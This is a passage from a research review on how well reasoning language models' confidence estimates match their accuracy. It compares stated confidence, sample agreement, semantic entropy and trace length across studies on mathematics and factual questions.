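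Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that some reasoning models avoid this problem. After reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread theirs across several options, and their calibration was mostly as good as that of base models, or better. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also weighed several options in their reasoning traces, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. The study did not vary the training, so it can't establish why the models differ. The R1 result is hard to reconcile with the collapse in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though the two studies used different prompts.

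Results in mathematics are further evidence that a finished trace doesn't always settle the answer. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, took completed traces from six text-only reasoning models, added "The final answer is" and had the model answer again. The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of incorrect ones. If every incorrect trace had given its original answer a 99% probability, nearly all of the new answers would have matched. The new answer's probability still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.726, but agreement among eight samples did so much better, at 0.878.

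The trace may also preserve information that the final probability loses. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that, on mathematical and logical problems, how a model's uncertainty changes over the whole trace strongly predicts whether its answer is right. A related effect appears when models grade text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that chain of thought often concentrates a model's probability on fewer scores, and that grading often improves without chain of thought.

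### Why pretraining should calibrate a model's answers

Sampling many traces and counting the answers estimates P(answer | question) without conditioning on any single trace. This estimate may still not match accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when it should.

They group sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They treat the most common answer as the model's prediction and use agreement among the samples as their signal.

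Suppose that on some set of questions a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the text that actually comes next. If all other answers count as one group, the part of the loss that comes from choosing between the two groups is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

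Lowering the top answer's probability to 60% would reduce this to 0.673. The model could do so by making every wording of the top answer less likely by the same factor and then rescaling:

$$\tilde p(z \mid q) \propto p(z \mid q)\,e^{\tau(c)} \quad \text{for every wording } z \text{ of the top answer}$$

The adjustment $\tau$ depends only on the confidence $c$, and here $\tau(0.7) \approx -0.44$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement the model can easily learn, so a base model should not stay miscalibrated if the correction is easy to learn.

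The correction is easy only if the model can predict its own answers. Because it writes one token at a time, it has to start adjusting at the first token. To make the answer Paris less likely, it must already be able to estimate how often it would answer Paris and how each possible first token changes that chance. Neither estimate requires the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only the link between calibration and loss. For the other steps, they prove weaker versions and rely on experiments. Their theory covers only questions similar to the training data.

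Reasoning can break this mechanism because a model often can't predict its answer to a hard mathematics problem before working through it. Reinforcement learning can break it by replacing the loss. If two answers have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, a model that always gives the likelier one gets an average reward of 0.60, while a model that chooses them 60% and 40% of the time gets 0.52. Maximising reward therefore leads the model to give one answer 100% of the time, although that answer has only a 60% chance of being right. After either change, the theory no longer gives a reason to expect good calibration, but it doesn't imply that calibration must get worse.

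### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers per question. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered with a word or phrase, with a sentence, or, for mathematics only, with chain of thought.

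Almost all base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, including models with under a billion parameters. Accuracy was not visibly related to calibration error in these tests. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. If A in the earlier example were right on nearly every such question, 60% agreement would be far too low as an estimate of confidence. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

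The team compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of different training stages. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, both trained with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between pairs of responses. This supports the claim that the training objective matters, but the comparison didn't test RLVR, the method that produces most reasoning models.

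In the most direct test of the theory, Nakkiran's team checked whether base models could learn to predict their own answers. They gave Qwen2.5 models of five sizes a small set of extra weights and trained them to produce, straight from a GSM8K question, the spread of answers they would normally give. Models that learned this well were also well calibrated. But there were only 15 cases, five sizes in each of three answer styles, and most failures involved chain of thought, so the correlation could partly reflect some other effect of reasoning. The smallest model is some evidence against this, because it also struggled to predict its answers when writing plain sentences, and its calibration was poor there too.

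The finding that reasoning harms the calibration of agreement seems to contradict Welch and colleagues, who found that reasoning lowered agreement's ECE in all 16 combinations of chat model and dataset. Much of the difference comes from how the models behaved without reasoning. Base models answering directly were already well calibrated, while the chat models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answering directly was right 38.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.528. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average agreement was about 91%. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy to 48% and made its answers more varied, with agreement falling to 82% by the same calculation, but it was still badly overconfident.

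Müller and colleagues also found that agreement was well calibrated in long scientific reasoning, using 685,000 responses to seven sets of questions. On multiple-choice questions, their models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. The distribution of those judgments is easier to predict than that of the open-ended answers in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests. Müller's team also used the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins as its main summary figure. That correlation would be perfect even if every confidence were 20 points too low, so it could miss the kind of underconfidence that Nakkiran's team found.

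## Getting one confidence estimate from a long reasoning trace

Combining two signals usually gives a better confidence estimate than using one. Stated confidence combines well with either agreement or trace length. Most of the evidence is about how well estimates rank answers, though, and estimates that rank answers well can still be far too high.

### Five estimates for one question

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model when a bridge opened, and it answers 1912. In ten separate traces, it answers 1912 six times, 1911 three times and 1913 once. The answer's token probability would be close to 1 after almost any of these traces, so it is little help. Here is what five other methods might give, with invented numbers:

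| Method | Input | Model calls | Result for "1912" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A prompt asking for a percentage | 1 | 85% |
| Second pass | The question, trace and answer, given to a fresh copy of the model | 2 | 60% |
| Agreement | Ten sampled answers | 10 | 0.6 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 10, plus a check of which answers match | 0.90 |
| Trace length | The trace's length and typical lengths for other questions | 1 | One standard deviation longer than average |

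Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if they all differed. If the four other answers had all been 1911, agreement would still be 0.6, but the entropy would fall to 0.67.

Semantic entropy and trace length aren't probabilities, so we can compute their AUROC but not their ECE until we convert them to probabilities. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts entropy to a confidence that is 1 at zero entropy and falls smoothly towards 0 as entropy rises. One such formula, $e^{-H}$, gives 0.41 for the bridge example, but it doesn't guarantee that 41% of answers with that score are right.

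### Asking for a second opinion

Mei and colleagues tested whether a model can correct its stated confidence by criticising its own trace. They gave the trace to a fresh copy of the model, which had to state a new confidence but could not change the answer. In the neutral version of the prompt, they asked the model to reason about its uncertainty, given the trace and the original confidence. In a stricter version they asked it to find flaws, and in the strictest they also hid the original confidence.

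On average across GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, the neutral prompt raised ECE slightly, while both prompts that asked for flaws lowered it. The largest improvements were on SimpleQA, the hardest set. On StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate, the strictest prompt made ECE slightly worse.

The effect of criticism also depended on the model. It made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 less overconfident but Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence of 90–95% nearly doubled. Claude was the best calibrated of the models at the start, so it had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain why its confidence rose.

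Asking for flaws might lower confidence in every answer, which would improve an overconfident model's calibration without making it better at spotting mistakes. AUROC would show whether this happened, but Mei's team reported only calibration errors.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured AUROC for a similar second pass, using three open-weight reasoning models. When the second pass checked the validity of the reasoning, AUROC was 0.738 in mathematics, 0.764 in other sciences and 0.715 in humanities. Asking for a confidence along with the answer gave 0.732, 0.772 and 0.700. A second pass that looked for hedging language had a lower AUROC in all three areas.

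These small differences hardly justify generating another long trace. Podolak and Verma had a separate model read the trace, which also gave about the same AUROC as the original model's stated confidence. If the same is true of o3-mini and R1, the second pass mainly lowered their overall confidence, which recalibration could do with much less compute.

### How many samples to draw

The main experiment by Del and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement on 17 tasks. The models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8B distillation of R1. For several samples, the team averaged the stated confidences of the traces that reached the most common answer. They also tested a combined score, the plain average of that figure and agreement. The table gives the AUROCs:

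| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. This is probably because each signal makes up for a weakness in the other. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so it can't rank the many questions on which both answers match. Stated confidence can rank those questions, and disagreement between the samples exposes some mistakes that the model stated with high confidence. The exact weighting hardly mattered, as long as the score used both signals.

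Del's team conclude that agreement does not overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples. This holds on average, but at eight samples agreement had the higher AUROC on four of the 17 tasks (AIME, law, physics and engineering). In law, the AUROC was 0.668 for agreement and 0.594 for stated confidence. The AIME result (0.900 against 0.817) is based on only 60 problems.

Agreement between a model's answers is a poor guide to confidence when the model repeats the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with thinking on than off in all ten comparisons of Qwen3 models with the same weights. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Thinking also leaves fewer wrong answers, so repeated mistakes are not necessarily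 more common overall.

Del's team did not report ECE, but *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports both ECE and AUROC for a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B, answering questions about tables. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.302 and an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than guessing. Agreement among five samples had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.752. Semantic entropy, also with five samples, had a similar AUROC and reduced ECE by at least half. For reasoning models, Welch and colleagues found that agreement generally performed better than answer-token probability on questions about images.

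*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller comparison, is less favourable to agreement. It tested gpt-4.1-mini, another chat model, on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence). But stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to answer, and a combination of the signals had the lowest ECE, 0.13. With only 50 questions, all of these differences could be due to chance.

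### Trace length as a confidence score

The length of a trace is a free signal, and it works even if the prompt never mentions confidence. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, treated shorter traces as more confident and tested this on ten datasets, mostly factual and medical questions. They also added length to stated confidence, after rescaling each to have the same mean and spread. These are the average AUROCs for 32B models that stated confidence as a number from 0 to 100:

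| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (chat) | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| iw-SFT | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |

Trace length was much more useful in the four reasoning models, which all come from the Qwen2.5-32B family. When confidence was stated as labelled levels instead of numbers, length beat stated confidence in all four. Across three prompts, the combination of length and stated confidence was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 cases.

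Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes informative only after reasoning training. One of several possible causes they tested was GRPO, whose original form divides each answer's contribution to the training objective by its length. This encourages short right answers and long wrong ones, because longer answers are penalized less for being wrong. But when they trained a 7B chat model with a variant that removes this division, the AUROC of length still rose from 0.558 to 0.591, slightly more than with standard GRPO.

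Question difficulty affects both length and accuracy, but it didn't fully explain the link between them either. On 10,000 mathematics problems, length still predicted correctness better than chance among problems of similar difficulty, though the difficulty ratings came from another language model and may be imprecise.

Devic's team favour an explanation based on "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" that tend to appear where the model could have continued in many ways. For OpenThinker2, counting the 50 strongest forking tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, against 0.728 for length with the same prompt. However, the two counts are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell which one is informative. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that counting hedges had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, which fell to 0.474, worse than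 guessing, after removing the effect of length.

The same paper disputes that a model needs reasoning training for length to be a useful confidence signal. On MATH-500, length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 in four reasoning models or modes and 0.878 in four without reasoning. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest score. The paper attributes the disagreement to the questions used, because a chat model's answers vary in length on open-ended mathematics but hardly vary on the questions Devic's team used.

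One of Devic's own results supports this. When the prompt asked for up to five guesses, the length of Qwen2.5-Instruct's answers on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.759, about the same as its stated confidence. The model probably listed more guesses when it was unsure, so longer answers reflected more uncertainty. Reasoning training is therefore not the only way to make length informative.

Trace length is still only a rough guide to whether a single answer is right. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the lengths of the two groups overlapped heavily. Length also transferred poorly in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, where its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 from MATH-500 to other benchmarks.

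### Combining signals from one trace

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tried to improve on length by counting both doubts and checks. Their score divides the number of hedges, such as "perhaps", by one more than the number of checking phrases, such as "let me verify". A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2. The full SELFDOUBT method adds stated confidence after putting the two on the same scale. The team tested seven reasoning models on three multiple-choice benchmarks:

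| Signal | Model calls | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 1 | 0.696 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.745 |
| Hedges and checks | 1 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence + trace length | 1 | 0.775 |
| Stated confidence + hedges and checks | 1 | 0.790 |

Both combinations beat semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute. The difference between them was not statistically significant, so trace length may be enough when collecting a list of hedges is inconvenient.

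Answers whose traces contained no hedges were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% overall, and this may be the most practical finding. These made up a quarter of all answers, but the share ranged from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic and Google provide only summaries of their models' traces, so the reliability of trusting answers without hedges depends partly on how much hesitation the summaries preserve, which a provider could change without changing the model.

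Adding more signals doesn't always help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* fitted a combination of six signals on MATH-500, but on the other four benchmarks the combination did no better than agreement among eight samples. This is compatible with the gains Del and colleagues reported, because the six signals did not include a stated confidence percentage and eight-sample agreement was already a strong baseline.

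### Wording that matches internal confidence

A different question is whether a model's wording reflects its own internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, call this faithful calibration. They studied seven models on five datasets: AIME, SuperGPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert questions), LegalBench and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1. The team compared this rating, $D$, with an estimate of internal confidence, $C$:

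$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

They averaged $F$ over the trace. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model can be faithful but poorly calibrated. If a model sounds 90% sure and its internal confidence is also 0.9, but only 40% of such answers are right, its wording is perfectly faithful but badly overconfident. If it sounds 60% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time, but its internal confidence is 0.95, its wording is well calibrated but its faithfulness is only 0.65.

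The results show that a model can be about equally faithful on benchmarks where its accuracy differs widely. An 8B distillation of R1 answered 63% of AIME problems correctly but only 6% of those in Humanity's Last Exam. Its faithfulness scores were 0.79 and 0.76 when the researchers estimated internal confidence from hidden states and token probabilities.

Gani and colleagues also compared chat models with versions fine-tuned on R1's traces. On SuperGPQA, this training made Qwen2.5-7B sound more hesitant, lowering its decisiveness from 0.96 to 0.58. Its internal confidence stayed above 0.9, so its faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The hesitant wording may still have been closer to the model's accuracy, since even the stronger 8B distillation of R1 answered only 40% of SuperGPQA questions correctly. The team did not report accuracy for this comparison, so we can't check this.

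The scores also depend on how internal confidence is measured. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with one based on resampling parts of the trace. The token measure has no natural upper limit, so the team divided it by 8 and capped it at 1. Dividing by another number would change the faithfulness scores even for the same model. The results are therefore better evidence that these signals diverge than that a model has a particular faithfulness score, such as 76%.

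### Measurement traps

Changing the prompt can improve one metric and worsen the other. When Devic and colleagues asked Skywork-OR1 for labelled confidence levels on MediQ, a set of medical questions, its ECE was 0.033 and its AUROC was 0.627. When they asked for a number instead, ECE worsened to 0.208 but AUROC improved to 0.709, and accuracy hardly changed. With labels, most of the model's confidences were simply close to its overall accuracy of 63%.

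Asking for numbers also makes ECE sensitive to the edges of the bins. Skywork-OR1 stated only multiples of 5, which can fall exactly on an edge. Suppose a model states 85% for 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and 90% for another 100, of which 80 are right. If the software defines the lower bin as "less than or equal to 90%", all 200 answers share a bin with a mean confidence and an accuracy of 87.5%, so the ECE is zero. If it uses "less than 90%", the two groups fall in separate bins, each is off by 10 points, and the ECE is 0.10.

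AUROC has a trap of its own on multiple-choice tests, because no signal can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random, with a chance $c$ of success, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)c$ and its AUROC can be at most

$$\frac{k}{a} + \frac{(1-k)\,c}{2a}$$

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* uses this limit to explain why agreement had an AUROC of only 0.605 for Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. The model answered 38.6% of the questions correctly, which implies that it solved only 18% and got more than half of its right answers by luck. That puts the limit at 0.735, so 0.605 is less poor than it looks, and comparing it directly with an AUROC from open-ended questions would be unfair.

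Token limits can make trace length look like a better confidence signal than it is. If a trace reaches the limit before the model answers, and the researchers count the missing answer as wrong, the longest traces are automatically errors. Devic's team allowed 4,096 tokens in their main tests, which a reasoning model can easily exceed on a hard question, whereas Del's team allowed 60,000. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* recommends reporting how many answers were cut off on each dataset, along with the share of questions that received a usable answer.

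Some complete answers are also unusable because the software can't find a confidence in them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, this left only 3 of 50 AIME problems with stated confidences. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), 9.6% of responses had no readable confidence, ranging from 2.7% to 25.9% across models. Of the readable confidences, 80.7% were the maximum value, whether or not the answer was right. Leaving out answers without a readable confidence can make a model look better than it is if they are mostly on hard questions.

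Recalibration can fix confidence estimates that rank answers well but are too high or too low. Researchers measure how often the model is right at each confidence level on questions with known answers, then replace each original confidence with the measured accuracy. A common method, isotonic regression, also requires that the new confidences never reverse the order of the original ones. Suppose a model gives 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0.43, although its AUROC is a perfect 1. Recalibration changes the 60% to 100% and the 50% to 0%, which reduces the ECE to zero.

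Recalibration mostly preserves the order of answers by confidence, so it leaves AUROC largely unchanged and can't add information about which answers are wrong. It also has to suit the model and the questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* fitted a confidence score on Gemma-3 and applied it to Olmo-3, another family of open models. The transferred score had an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself. AUROC stayed above 0.80 in five of the six transfers between model families, so transferred scores usually still ranked answers well, even when their percentages were poorly calibrated.

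## Whether gains on mathematics carry over to factual recall

Reasoning models' calibration gains on mathematics carry over only partly to factual recall. On hard factual questions, the stated confidence of distilled reasoning models is worse calibrated than that of chat models of the same size, and the distilled models almost stop declining to answer. The much larger DeepSeek R1 is better calibrated than DeepSeek's chat model V3, though not with every prompt. Except in the last part of this section, the tests are closed-book, meaning the model answers from memory without web search.

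### What thinking can add to a memory

Working through a mathematics problem can expose a mistake. For example, a model can substitute its solution to an equation back in and check whether the two sides match. It has no such check when recalling the year a chemist won an award. If it writes "2019" and generates another thousand thinking tokens, it gains no evidence about the year unless those tokens bring up something related that it learned in training.

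Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn this idea into a mathematical limit. They consider facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as an obscure person's birthday. If $m$ answers are equally likely beforehand, and the trained model contains an amount of information $I$ about the right one, then no amount of thinking can get around

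$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

With 365 possible birthdays and no information, the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time, and pure guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. This limits the model's accuracy but not its calibration, since a model that guesses a date and states 0.3% confidence is almost perfectly calibrated. Thinking could still improve calibration on such questions if it helped the model recognize that it doesn't know the answer.

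Many other factual errors occur because the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

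In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. In one test, they replaced each reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. They used SimpleQA Verified (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 questions selected and corrected from OpenAI's SimpleQA. Accuracy was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with thinking off, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. The team also extracted facts from real traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with thinking off. The model recalled more answers than it did after meaningless text of similar length, so related facts provide a further benefit. In one example, a list of the first nine kings of Nepal helped it name the tenth.

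Neither study measured confidence, but recall by association could make confidence less reliable because the model may invent the related facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of traces whose facts were all correct and in 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. A gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. An invented fact can seem to support an answer as well as a true one, so a model that judges its answer by its trace may not lower its confidence.

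Training on mathematics also doesn't seem to teach models to recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions and found that they don't reason their best by default when recalling facts, and that explicitly telling them to think step by step, which they don't need in mathematics, can help. RLVR on factual questions improved their recall.

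### Calibration on SimpleQA and FreshQA

Zeng and colleagues took the eight models they had tested on mathematics and science and tested them on factual questions from SimpleQA and FreshQA. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short questions. FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time and questions based on a false premise. The researchers prompted each model for its best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

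| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | FreshQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (chat) | 0.060 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.383 | 0.436 | 0.726 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.057 | 0.719 | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.523 | 0.754 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 0.053 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.327 | 0.514 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.053 | 0.623 | 0.615 | 0.352 | 0.438 | 0.732 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.073 | 0.702 | 0.611 | 0.363 | 0.483 | 0.769 |
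| Skywork-32B | 0.068 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.362 | 0.442 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 0.214 | 0.515 | 0.695 | 0.524 | 0.356 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.297 | 0.324 | 0.705 | 0.535 | 0.299 | 0.767 |

At 32B, distillation raised the ECE on SimpleQA from 0.623 to 0.702, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.624. Together, the two stages left calibration on SimpleQA almost unchanged, although they had greatly improved it on AIME. At 14B, distillation also raised the ECE, and reinforcement learning reversed only a small part of that increase.

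AUROC hardly differed among the three 32B models on SimpleQA, and on FreshQA it rose from 0.732 to 0.769 after distillation and 0.789 after reinforcement learning. The reasoning models were at least as good as the non-reasoning model at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but their confidence was too high overall.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that only the large reasoning model, R1, was consistently better calibrated on factual questions than its chat counterpart, V3. Their test of other prompts weakens that conclusion. When a model answered first and rated its answer in a separate turn, R1's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.551, worse than V3's 0.500. R1 was still better on FreshQA, but only slightly (0.324 against 0.338).

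### The questions that chat models declined

These ECE figures cover only the questions that a model attempted, which is a problem because a model that declines its hardest questions is scored on an easier set. Across both sets, the 32B chat model declined 2,492 questions, roughly half, while the distilled model declined 76 and the reinforcement learning model 63. At 14B, the chat model declined 1,136, the distilled model 102 and the reinforcement learning model 103. V3 declined 480 and R1 declined 81.

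Suppose a chat model and a reasoning model know the same facts and would state the same confidence in each answer. Given 100 questions, either model would get 20 of the 40 easier ones right, stating 85% confidence in each answer, and 3 of the 60 harder ones, stating 75%. The chat model declines the harder questions, while the reasoning model answers all 100.

| Model | Answered | Right | Mean confidence | ECE |
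|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 20 | 85% | 0.35 |
| Reasoning | 100 | 23 | 79% | 0.56 |

The reasoning model looks far worse calibrated, even though its mean confidence is lower and the two models agree on every question they both answered.

To deal with this, Zeng and colleagues compared the models on questions that both kinds of model answered, and separately reported results for questions that only the reasoning models answered. The table pools SimpleQA and FreshQA. As before, the sum of accuracy and ECE is an estimate of mean confidence.

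| Model | Both answered: accuracy | ECE | Sum | Chat model declined: accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (chat) | 0.125 | 0.598 | 0.72 | – | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.105 | 0.692 | 0.80 | 0.024 | 0.718 | 0.74 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 0.100 | 0.684 | 0.78 | 0.028 | 0.690 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.174 | 0.591 | 0.77 | – | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.175 | 0.640 | 0.82 | 0.037 | 0.717 | 0.75 |
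| Skywork-32B | 0.171 | 0.600 | 0.77 | 0.032 | 0.653 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 0.275 | 0.496 | 0.77 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.346 | 0.317 | 0.66 | 0.114 | 0.371 | 0.49 |

On shared questions, Skywork-32B was about as well calibrated as the chat model, but the distilled models were still worse. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of about 0.68 over everything it answered, weighting the two groups by size, which is 0.09 higher than the chat model's. The gap was 0.05 on shared questions, so selection explains a little under half of the 0.09. At 14B, selection explains almost none of the gap, because the chat model declined fewer questions and the distilled model was also badly calibrated on the shared ones.

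Even the shared questions slightly favour the chat model, because the set depended largely on which questions it answered. A reasoning model might do well on different questions, but that can't matter much here, since the small reasoning models got only 2–4% of the declined questions right.

The practical harm is clearest on the declined questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered more than 2,400 questions that the chat model had declined. About 90 of its answers were right and more than 2,300 were wrong, with a mean confidence of around 75%. R1 was more cautious, with a mean confidence of about 66% on the questions that V3 also answered and 49% on those that V3 declined. R1 therefore expressed some of its uncertainty as lower confidence instead of declining, but 49% is still far above its accuracy of 11%.

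Zeng and colleagues take the drop in abstention as a sign that small reasoning models are less aware of the limits of their knowledge. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because the models were told to give a best guess and were never offered the option of declining. Their high confidence in answers that are almost always wrong is much better evidence.

R1-Distill-Qwen started from a base model and so missed the usual chat training, but this doesn't seem to be the cause. OpenThinker2-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B started from instruction-tuned models and still declined only 43 and 78 questions, while the 70B chat model declined 1,107.

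### Why two studies of the same models disagree

Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's stated confidence was better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's on TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for the same two models on SimpleQA and FreshQA, so model size can't explain the disagreement. Size might explain why R1 did better than the small reasoning models, but R1's training was also different.

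The prompt format explains part of it. Zeng's team asked for a percentage, and when Yoon's team also asked for free-form numbers, the distilled model had almost no advantage in expected calibration error (ECE).

Difficulty probably explains much of the rest. With free numbers in both studies, the distilled model's ECE was 0.011 lower than the chat model's on TriviaQA, but 0.006 higher on NonambigQA, 0.045 higher on FreshQA and 0.079 higher on SimpleQA. The distilled model's accuracy fell in the same order, from about 73% to 49%, 36% and 7%. Plausibly, thinking helps a model judge a fact it has partly learned, but not one it never learned. However, the question sets differ in other ways, and only the SimpleQA and FreshQA comparisons are known to involve many declined questions.

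Whether the models had to answer also matters, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because the distilled model was still worse on the shared questions. The published data can't separate the remaining effects of format and difficulty, but a test on SimpleQA that used the labelled confidence levels and counted every refusal would.

Differences in difficulty may also help explain why a short trace raised AUROC so much on Podolak and Verma's factual questions. They combined questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from SimpleQA, so a model could raise its AUROC just by getting better at telling the easy set from the hard one. On SimpleQA alone, Zeng and colleagues found no difference in AUROC between the 32B chat and reasoning models.

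### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that RLVR tends to turn abstentions into confident answers. Their factual test gives the same abstention counts, shared accuracies and ECEs as Zeng and colleagues' test, and the two papers have authors in common, so it is not a second piece of evidence.

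The figures also don't fit the paper's emphasis on RLVR. At both Qwen sizes, nearly all of the fall in abstention came with distillation, before the models had any RLVR of their own. RLVR then left the number of abstentions almost unchanged at 14B and lowered it only from 76 to 63 at 32B. It also slightly improved calibration. RLVR could still be an indirect cause, because the distilled models learned from the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues note that fine-tuning on reasoning traces can have similar drawbacks.

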